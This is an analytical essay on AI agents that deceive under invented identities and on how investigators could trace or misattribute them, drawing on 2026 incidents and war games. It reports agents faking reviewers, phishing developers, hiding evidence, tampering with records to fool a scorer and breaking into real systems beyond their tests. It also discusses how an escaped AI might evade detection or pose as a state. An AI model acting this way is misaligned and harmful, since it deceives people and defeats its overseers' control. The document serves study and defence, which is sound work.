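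An AI can also pass as a person more easily than as a particular kind of person. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. An AI posing as an intelligence officer might have the same difficulty with a partner who had worked for the real service. The partner could ask about people he had served with and how the service treated its sources, and much of what he knew would never have been published.

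## AI systems that acted under false or unknown identities in 2026

In the experiments on imitation, researchers told the models whom to impersonate. In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people without being told to and used them to try to deceive a real programmer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

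### An invented reviewer

AISI ran 122 tests with seven models to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. In ten of the tests, between 25 and 28 July, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

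Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The 21 percent covers any action outside the test, not only deception, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found an open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The project had nothing to do with the test, but the agent apparently mistook it for part of the test and tried to add malicious code to it. To succeed, it had to persuade a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts.

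The agent looked up the maintainers' public profiles, opened an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and used it to offer its change as an ordinary bug fix. It then opened another account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for the change, and emailed both maintainers under invented names. A maintainer who gave in would have unknowingly helped the agent.

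A GitHub user from outside the project became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this and, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence and claimed the malicious part had got in by accident. The invented reviewer reported finding nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for checking. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the reviewer's message by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also considered continuing under a new identity.

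### How AISI found out

A maintainer refused the code, and the whole sequence lasted about a day and a half. The outside user had recognised malware without needing to know who or what had written it.

AISI discovered the agent on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

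The agent's use of Tor to hide from GitHub exposed it to AISI. A website can learn very little about a visitor who uses Tor, but whoever runs the visitor's machine can easily notice the Tor traffic. If an escaped AI ran on an unsupervised machine, no operator would be watching for that traffic.

AISI was also somewhat lucky. The alert came from general monitoring of its systems, and AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. If it had missed the Tor traffic, the public evidence would have been a rejected piece of malware and a few fake accounts. Investigators would probably have blamed a human criminal. After detecting the traffic, AISI told GitHub what had happened and worked with the company to notify the users the agent had contacted.

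The accounts would also have confused an investigator who assumed that each belonged to one person. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later agents did. A false identity can therefore outlast the agent that created it, since another agent could have carried on under the same name if AISI had stopped only the first.

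### Whether the agent thought the people were real

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models trained to behave well would need that instruction. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Faulty prompts don't explain every case, because the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

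The agent's beliefs are less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". But the agent also seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed and says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real-world effects.

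Whether the agent knew its recipients were real makes no difference to the maintainers, who received the same messages either way, but it affects what the incident implies about other situations. An agent that believes it is writing to characters in an exercise is doing something close to what models were asked to do in the imitation experiments. An agent that knowingly deceives real people is more likely to do so outside a test too.

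At one point, the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning stopped summarising and wrote that it would not help with plans involving social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). According to The Record, AISI took this as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal does suggest that the agent was planning to deceive somebody, but it can't show whether the agent thought the developers were real, because the summarising model would presumably have reacted in the same way to a plan for deceiving fictional ones.

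### An AI that nobody claimed

AISI was running the agent itself, so it knew which AI was responsible as soon as it looked. Hugging Face had no such inside knowledge that month when it had to work out who or what had broken into its systems.

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. They logged in under other people's names, using login details they had found exposed on the internet. AISI noted that this incident, unlike its own, did not involve deceiving people. The incident is a useful natural experiment in attribution because Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately for several days before they discovered they were looking at the same agents.

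| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Detected the intrusion and shut the agents out | Did not know its agents were responsible |
| 16 | Announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, using an unknown model | Had not made the connection |
| 17 | Heard from OpenAI as a concerned customer | Asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 | Was still investigating | Received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
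| 20 | Told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and made the link |
| 21 | Was working with OpenAI on the investigation | Publicly admitted that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face quickly recognised that its attacker was an AI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the activity ended, the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from end to end. It had seen many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and the software appeared to be based on a framework for AI security research. Its staff used their own AI model to review more than 17,000 recorded events within hours.

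This shows that investigators can suspect an AI, but Hugging Face is not a typical victim. Its staff work with AI models every day, and few other organisations could have analysed the attack as they did. The agents also acted on a scale and at a speed that no human team could match, whereas an AI that sent a courier a few messages a week would not stand out in this way.

The company did not know which model the agents were using. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines but has been tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses are consistent with a human attacker using a model to commit crimes.

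The agents' developer was running them, with reduced safeguards, to measure how well they could hack. Hugging Face's published list of possibilities did not include this explanation, just as a government's list of suspects might not include an AI acting alone. Hugging Face had established that a machine carried out the attack, but it had not identified the attacker, because it did not know that the attack had no human sponsor.

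### An owner that did not know

OpenAI was just as uninformed. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. If Hugging Face had asked whether OpenAI's models were responsible, OpenAI's staff could sincerely have said they had no reason to think so. Unlike a guilty state, which usually knows it is lying when it denies an attack, a developer may deny one in good faith because it has not yet examined its own records.

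A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June about agents taking the same kind of test, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using an internal software service to leave one another messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop testing. On 4 July the agents' activity put that service out of action, and OpenAI then found that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, when the managers responsible for security incidents did not yet realize that the agents were communicating.

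OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face after agents set off a monitoring tool on 19 July by breaking into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says these break-ins played no part in the attack. If all the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role.

While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

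An attacker could plant a server name to frame OpenAI, much as the makers of Olympic Destroyer planted a Lazarus header. The matching credentials were more convincing because the two companies had found them independently, OpenAI in its own agents' files and Hugging Face among the things its intruder had stolen. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI by itself, but it would still have needed OpenAI to check its agents' files to rule out a frame-up.

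On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that all the evidence suggested they had been trying to solve their test. The announcement came eight days after the activity ended, whereas Britain took 32 months to name the GRU for the attack on the Winter Olympics. The comparison makes attribution look easier than it is, because OpenAI came forward on its own, while Russia had every reason to keep quiet. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done, and no investigator had such records from inside the GRU.

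On 29 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) noted that it was still unclear when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August resolved this, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treated the week's delay as one of the report's main revelations.

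Independent researchers also needed time to confirm that no person had ordered the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, that their instructions did not ask for it, and that when agents tampered with records of their actions, they were trying to mislead an automated scorer rather than people. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI to read them and warn that it may have made errors they didn't catch. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning when it made its first assessment, and an attack ordered by a person might have looked exactly the same in its logs.

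The files the agents sought could have given investigators another clue. OpenAI says the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material about the test they were taking. They copied, among other things, a private archive belonging to a benchmark of AI hacking ability. A thief could perhaps sell that archive, but it is more obviously useful to an AI being tested. An investigator who asked who would want such files might have thought of an AI developer fairly early.

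### Four incidents without concealment

Anthropic reported similar incidents, three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a fuller assessment in September. In each case, a Claude model taking a hacking test was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had given it access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

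Anthropic concluded in September that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these four incidents. It also found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. The assessment does not cover AISI's tests. Mythos 5 concealed nothing in Anthropic's test, but in AISI's tests it rewrote its history and invented a witness.

The difference may lie in what each task required. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. Mythos 5 did not have to persuade a reviewer, whereas in AISI's test the agent had to get past one person to reach its goal, and another person publicly accused it. If this explanation is right, the lack of concealment in the four incidents is weak evidence of what the models would do when somebody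 objects.

The PyPI incident also shows that simple identity checks can hinder an AI. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to register an email address. It tried and failed to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, then found a free email provider and opened the account. GPT-5.6 Sol had less trouble in AISI's tests, where it registered with six internet services and got past four checks meant to block automated users. Such checks take an agent time to pass, and an AI that needed many separate identities for its partners would have to pass them repeatedly.

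In July, Anthropic said that, based on their written reasoning, the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the internet was simulated. By September, it considered that conclusion too strong. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but continued in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

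This makes AISI's uncertainty harder to resolve. If a bias towards finishing the task affects what Mythos 5 says about whether its surroundings are real, its remarks about the maintainers are poor evidence of what it believed. The same bias can mislead a supervisor. Anthropic found in testing that an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Mythos 5 had not set out to deceive the monitor, so an overseer who watches only for deliberate concealment may miss such a case.

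### Willingness and skill

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people should be careful about calling such agents rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In her view, talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more worried. He points out that agents at several companies repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised, even though the companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in their test.

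Mitchell's explanation fits the break-ins well but the invented reviewer less well, because a request to hack a simulated network doesn't obviously include lying to a stranger. The AISI incident therefore gives some evidence that a model will create false identities when they are useful, even if nobody suggests it. It gives much less evidence that a model would do so for a purpose of its own, because everything the agents did served a task that people had set, and none of them had a plan extending beyond it.

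Training may also reduce this willingness. When Anthropic recreated a faulty hacking test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the recreation, so the lower rate may not hold in real situations.

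The agent in AISI's test was not very good at deception. It chose the wrong target, and its invented reviewer convinced neither the user who had found the malware nor the maintainer. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent also lost little by failing because it could open another account, whereas a human intelligence officer who is caught may go to prison.

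The maintainers had an advantage that many partners would lack, because they could judge the code without forming any opinion of the person who sent it. The outside user could also run it to see what it did. Tomas can't test Viktor's story that way, because if he opens a parcel, he will find the computer parts Viktor told him to expect. The agent's failure on GitHub is therefore only weak evidence that an AI would fail to deceive a courier.

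### Why people could trace these agents

All these agents were running in tests set up by a developer or an official institute, so somebody had records of what they did. Even so, Anthropic took until August 2026 to find its fourth incident, which had happened in January, because an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared a failure to monitor the agents. The public record of AI incidents therefore has the same bias as the record of Russian sabotage, because it leaves out any agent whose logs nobody read.

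None of these agents posed as a state, so the incidents can't show whether investigators would have seen through such a cover. Hugging Face came closest to facing that problem, because for several days it did not know who owned the agents attacking it, and the agents had done nothing to suggest an owner. If they had left clues pointing to North Korea, Hugging Face would have had to weigh those against the name of an OpenAI server, when OpenAI itself did not know its agents were involved.

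## The traces that could lead investigators back to an AI

OpenAI could confirm that its agents had broken into Hugging Face because it had the agents' files. Detectives who suspect Viktor, the invented officer who hired Tomas, would start with only Tomas's phone, some payments and perhaps a few network records. They would have to find out whether a machine wrote Viktor's messages, whose account or computer it used, and whether a person was directing it.

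### What experts would look for

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber defence and open-source investigation, and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave. They considered two threat models, an escaped agent and an institution's own AI that drifts from its purpose. Nine of the traces apply to an escaped agent, such as the one that might be behind Viktor.

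They rated each trace on how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal. The table shows the five traces they rated most revealing and the one they rated least revealing.

| Trace | Feasibility of detection | Value if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates people or defies instructions | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
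| Network traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Activity round the clock or at superhuman speed | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informed guesses. When the study came out in June 2026, there was no confirmed case of an uncontrolled AI to test them against. Only three of the interviews covered how such an AI would behave, and only four covered the equipment it would need.

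The rating for published conversations is based on experience with ordinary chatbots. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming over six months. But those users generally knew they were talking to an AI. Tomas believes Viktor is a spy and has good reason to keep their messages secret, so the messages would probably come to light only after his arrest.

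All three behaviour specialists thought the most reliable sign was effort out of proportion to its purpose. One explained that human attackers have limited time and energy, so they do the minimum. A person disguising a program might scramble one function and rename a few variables, whereas an AI might scramble the whole program. He also imagined an AI that always worked at the level of a state's best hackers, even when its goals were insignificant. The attack on Hugging Face a month later fits this description quite well, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to do better on a test. But one case isn't enough to tell how often human attackers would fit the description too.

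The specialists gave round-the-clock activity a low rating because an AI could easily keep human hours. Attackers and defenders have also competed over timing for years, so a capable AI would know that defenders look at it. One specialist thought there might be no difference to find, since an agent without a deadline could work at an ordinary pace anyway. Superhuman speed or stamina is still good evidence of a machine, however. Interviewees mentioned an agent that had been active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break.

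Some of the remaining traces are absences. Human hackers often buy stolen passwords in criminal markets, but an AI might carry out every step itself and leave no trail there. Investigators are also increasingly suspicious of people with no old accounts and no history on other websites. Viktor would fail that check, but so would a real intelligence officer using an invented name.

### A skilled machine or a person with one

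The specialists explain excessive thoroughness by comparing an AI with a person who works by hand, but a person who directs an AI also gets its patience and skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. In one case, a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims. A year earlier, such a campaign would have required many skilled people.

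A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts the company had banned for cyber-related violations found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. State-level skill used for a trivial goal may therefore mean only that someone with a trivial goal has a good model. In Tomas's case, that combination would make a foreign service look less likely, but it wouldn't help detectives tell whether a criminal had used AI or an AI had acted alone.

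### Traffic to the model companies

A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called monitoring traffic to the model companies "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". His reason was that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few companies run such models for customers, and an agent that relies on one of these companies has to send its requests to that company. Network records can show that a computer contacted the company even when they don't show what it sent.

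But many ordinary programmers contact the same companies all day. Bollinger and her co-authors acknowledge that the amount of traffic is not a reliable signal by itself and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. Viktor's few messages a week would show neither. Payments might not stand out either. By the study's estimate, a highly active agent producing 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day would pay about $75 a day, or roughly $27,000 a year. A provider with many business customers would have little reason to question a bill that size.

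Other interviewees were less hopeful than the director. A software engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended investigating agents as if they were human suspects. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically had never really succeeded.

Network traffic may be more useful for following up a lead than for finding one. If the police already had the address of the computer that sent Viktor's messages, they could see from its connections that it was also contacting a particular model company, and would then know whom to ask for records.

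### How the hardware changes the trail

If the AI runs on its developer's servers, outsiders can see almost nothing, so tracing the AI depends on whether the developer reads its own records in time. Bollinger and colleagues imagine an agent that spends several weeks obtaining extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

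Once the AI moves to rented cloud machines, different companies hold different parts of the evidence. The cloud company has the billing records and can see how heavily a customer uses its processors. If the AI also buys answers from a model company, that company has the text. Outsiders can search public records of web addresses and security certificates for servers that seem to belong together, but this rarely reveals much. Copies on new machines are the trace whose detection goes from low to high feasibility when investigators can demand companies' data. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily.

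An AI that runs entirely on private hardware leaves almost no trace that outsiders can see, because it has no provider and receives no bills. Bollinger and her co-authors note that reports from people who dealt with such an agent may be the only outside evidence that it exists. Tomas could therefore be the most important witness. His parcels could also be evidence, since computer parts on their way to a warehouse help show what the sponsor is building. The AI would probably need more than a home computer. An interviewee who builds AI products said that models running on equipment worth less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", although that may change.

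An escaped AI becomes harder to trace to its original developer as it stops using things the developer has on record. At first it depends on the laboratory's machines and login details. Later it may rent a server with money it earned through an account it opened from another server. Each record then leads only to the previous step, so an investigator has to follow all of them backwards. If there were six steps and each record had an 80 percent chance of surviving, the whole chain would have only a 26 percent chance of surviving. The real figure is unknown. Bollinger and colleagues note that the technical literature describes which traces agents can produce, but not how many of them last or for how long.

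### Tracing an agent to an account

Investigators may be able to skip most of those steps if the agent is still using a commercial model. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding the customer account behind an agent. They start from the problem that the victim sees what the agent does but not which account is paying for the model, while the model company sees the account but not what the agent does in the world. The same problem delayed Hugging Face and OpenAI in July.

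Their method connects the two by giving the agent something distinctive to read. Suppose the police have Tomas's phone and write to Viktor in Tomas's name, mentioning a made-up reference number and noting the time. If Viktor is an agent using a commercial model, its software will probably pass the message to that model to write a reply. The police then ask the model company to search its records from those few minutes for the number. A match identifies the session and the account.

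An exact number may be lost if the agent's software summarises or rewrites messages before passing them on, so the researchers also tested signals that depend on meaning or style, such as the writer's mood or habits of expression. Many innocent conversations have one such feature, so the investigator secretly chooses a combination, and the company looks for sessions that contain most of it. The table gives the results with five features per session, including tests against an operator who knew every feature the investigator might choose and tried to remove them.

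| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found despite the operator's resistance | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 97% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96% | 71% | 3.6% |

Resistance worked best in conversations, the setting closest to Viktor's dealings with Tomas. But in a separate set of hacking exercises, removing the features cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent, because the agent lost information it needed for the task.

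Even a small error rate produces many false matches at a large company. If 10,000 conversations were active during those few minutes, an error rate of 1.5 percent would produce about 150 false matches. Chocron and colleagues therefore expect the company to treat the result as a list of candidates for review. The police could narrow the list by writing to Viktor again with different features. If the errors were independent, only about two innocent accounts would match both times, and the right account would do so in about 93 percent of cases.

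These figures come from stored web pages, custom-built hacking exercises and conversations that a small model generated. Nobody has yet reported a trial on a model company's real records. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The method needs no cooperation from the agent or its operator, but it does require the model company to keep records that link sessions to accounts, accept the request and search honestly. Investigators who don't know which model an agent uses would have to ask several companies. The method also excludes agents that run their own models, so it wouldn't help against an AI on private hardware.

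Finding the account may not reveal who is using it. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a search during that time would have led to the key's rightful owner. But the company could still cut off the account and read the messages sent from it to the model. If a person had given Viktor his instructions, those messages might include them.

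### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

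Anthropic could see from the records what the AI did and when people stepped in. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which the company took as proof that nobody was typing each command. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to exploit a weakness or which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

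All this was evidence of a human sponsor, but not specifically a Chinese one. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored without publishing its reasons. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of them in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

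Outsiders can do little to check this attribution. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical details that other organisations could use to recognise the same attackers. Klein responded to similar criticism by saying that the company had shared them privately with partners.

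### A state using an AI, or an AI posing as a state

Nothing suggests that GTG-1002 was an AI acting alone, but the evidence Anthropic found does not rule out an AI pretending to be the Chinese state. The speed of the requests would look the same whether the sponsor was a state or an AI. Any sponsor careful to maintain its cover would have chosen similar targets and kept similar office hours, and working hours are the kind of evidence that Bollinger's specialists trusted least. Overlaps with earlier Chinese groups are better evidence, but Turla's use of Iranian servers shows that they are not conclusive.

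The human decisions seem more convincing, since an AI acting alone has nobody to approve its plans. But a model company receives only text, which doesn't show whether a person or another program wrote it. Anthropic stressed that it could see only how the group used Claude. If another company's model had been giving the orders, Claude's records might have looked much the same.

In 2025 there was good reason to dismiss that possibility, because AI could not yet do the operators' job. Klein told CyberScoop that building the software that coordinated Claude's work was the hardest part and needed people. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. This reason has since weakened. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that free software reproduced much of the coordination. In a Russian espionage operation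 it calls GTG-20006, the human operator mainly adjusted the instructions for automated work. An investigator who saw GTG-1002's records today would have less reason to assume that a person was giving the orders.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use an American one whose owner was likely to catch the group. She concluded that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Her explanation is reasonable if the sponsor must be a state, but an AI posing as China might well use an American system too, because it would have to use whichever models it could get.

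Other evidence would better distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic saw signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to additional teams. If investigators traced those teams to a ministry, that would be good evidence of a state, because somebody there would have wanted the results. One of the operators in GTG-20006 used the name "JackPoterz". If investigators found such a name in records from before AI could run an operation, the sponsor would more likely be human. An operation that kept setting up new copies of the same model would instead point towards an AI, though a state that had stolen a model might do this too.

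The best evidence would be a record of what the AI had been told to do, like the one independent researchers had for the attack on Hugging Face. Only the developer is likely to hold such a record, so investigators could end up relying mainly on the company whose model was under suspicion. Several of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned against treating AI companies as neutral sources. Investigators would have good reason to believe a company that said its own model had hired Tomas without any human direction, because the admission would be so damaging, but good reason to ask for the records if it blamed a foreign government.

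## How officials respond when they cannot tell who is behind an attack

Detectives can spend months working out who hired Tomas, but a government has to respond to a deadly attack within days. No government has yet had to respond to an attack by an AI acting alone, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises in which officials and experts act out an imagined crisis.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

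Smith and colleagues at RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers had targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody could tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and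 begun taking over factories. They did not communicate with the players, and nobody knew what they wanted.

In every run, the players debated whom to blame, because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
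| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought the United States could not mobilise against China while also asking for its close cooperation against an AI. They were also reluctant to wait for better evidence because they feared further attacks, and this fear pushed them towards more aggressive action.

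### What blaming a state would gain an AI

An AI that made this attack look Chinese would gain time. If the number of machines running its copies doubled every two days, there would be about eleven times as many after a week. American officials would have spent that week preparing to confront China instead of working with China to lock down networks.

The accusation could also make cooperation harder after the truth came out. After sending warships towards Taiwan, Washington would have to tell Beijing that an AI was responsible and ask for help. Chinese officials might suspect a trick, or blame an American company for building the AI. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) about an unofficial exercise between the two countries in which an algorithm was at fault. The participants quickly recognised that if either country said it had killed a member of the other's military by accident, nobody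 would believe it. China would have the same difficulty being believed if it truthfully denied the cyberattack.

Three war games described in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) bear on how convincing the AI's cover would have to be. The games, held at CSIS, a Washington think tank, varied how sure the players could be about the attacker. Senior experts again played cabinet members, and at the end the organisers asked them whether the United States was at war.

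| Suspect | Attack | Confidence in attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power cuts in winter, a few indirect deaths | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, tens of deaths | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, thousands of deaths | High | 8 of 9 |

Doubt about who was responsible slowed the players down. In the Russian game, one security company blamed Moscow and another blamed activists, possibly based in Romania. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". But other players were willing to accuse Russia before they had proof, and most of the group thought the country was at war. A weak cover might therefore gain an AI some time, and a stronger one could lead to retaliation against the wrong country.

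The suspects' other actions also made them look guilty. Russia was renewing its war in Ukraine, and China was blockading Taiwan. In the Chinese game, the blockade seemed to make players less inclined to question who had poisoned the water. An AI that struck during such a crisis might need very little forged evidence. But the players in that game were also reacting to the blockade, so their answers don't show how far they would have gone in response to the water attack alone. The Iranian game had the best evidence, the most deaths and the weakest opponent. Harding wants 30 to 40 more games to separate such factors.

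None of the players asked what the attacker had intended until the organisers raised the question, and most then said the intent didn't matter. This could help an AI whose attack made no sense for its apparent sponsor.

However, an AI would have reasons to avoid starting such a quarrel. A war between the United States and China could destroy the power stations and data centres it depends on. A deadly attack would also lead a government to investigate as thoroughly as it could. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would usually do better to avoid causing a crisis and keep its false sponsor in reserve in case the police stopped someone like Tomas.

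### A channel to Beijing

Players in all four RAND runs wanted the United States to set up a private channel with China in advance so the two could coordinate against a rogue AI. The governments have since taken steps towards regular contact, including a dialogue launched after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) discuss the dialogue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, with technical experts alongside senior officials, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Before talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss loss of control explicitly.

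In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent dialogue about AI incidents, based partly on the two countries' experience of military talks about safety at sea. Such a dialogue might let an accused government share technical evidence before the other side retaliated, but a guilty government could also use it to falsely blame an AI.

### Measures that do not depend on the culprit

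Some of the RAND players looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Isolating data centres could do a hidden AI the most harm, but officials would have to choose the right ones. They could act without knowing who was behind the attack, though their choice of data centres would depend on whom they suspected. If they believed Chinese hackers were responsible, they would probably start with the servers that had launched the attack. The AI could have rented those servers for the purpose while running somewhere else.

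Stronger defences would make further attacks harder for any attacker, including an AI, but they would not delete an AI's existing copies. An AI that wanted only to keep running and obtain more computers could avoid the defended systems. Disabling robots would remove one way for it to act physically, but it could still hire couriers.

At least some players in every run also wanted to use AI for cyberdefence. This might be the best way to match the attacker's speed, but officials who had not identified the sponsor could end up relying on the model behind the attack.

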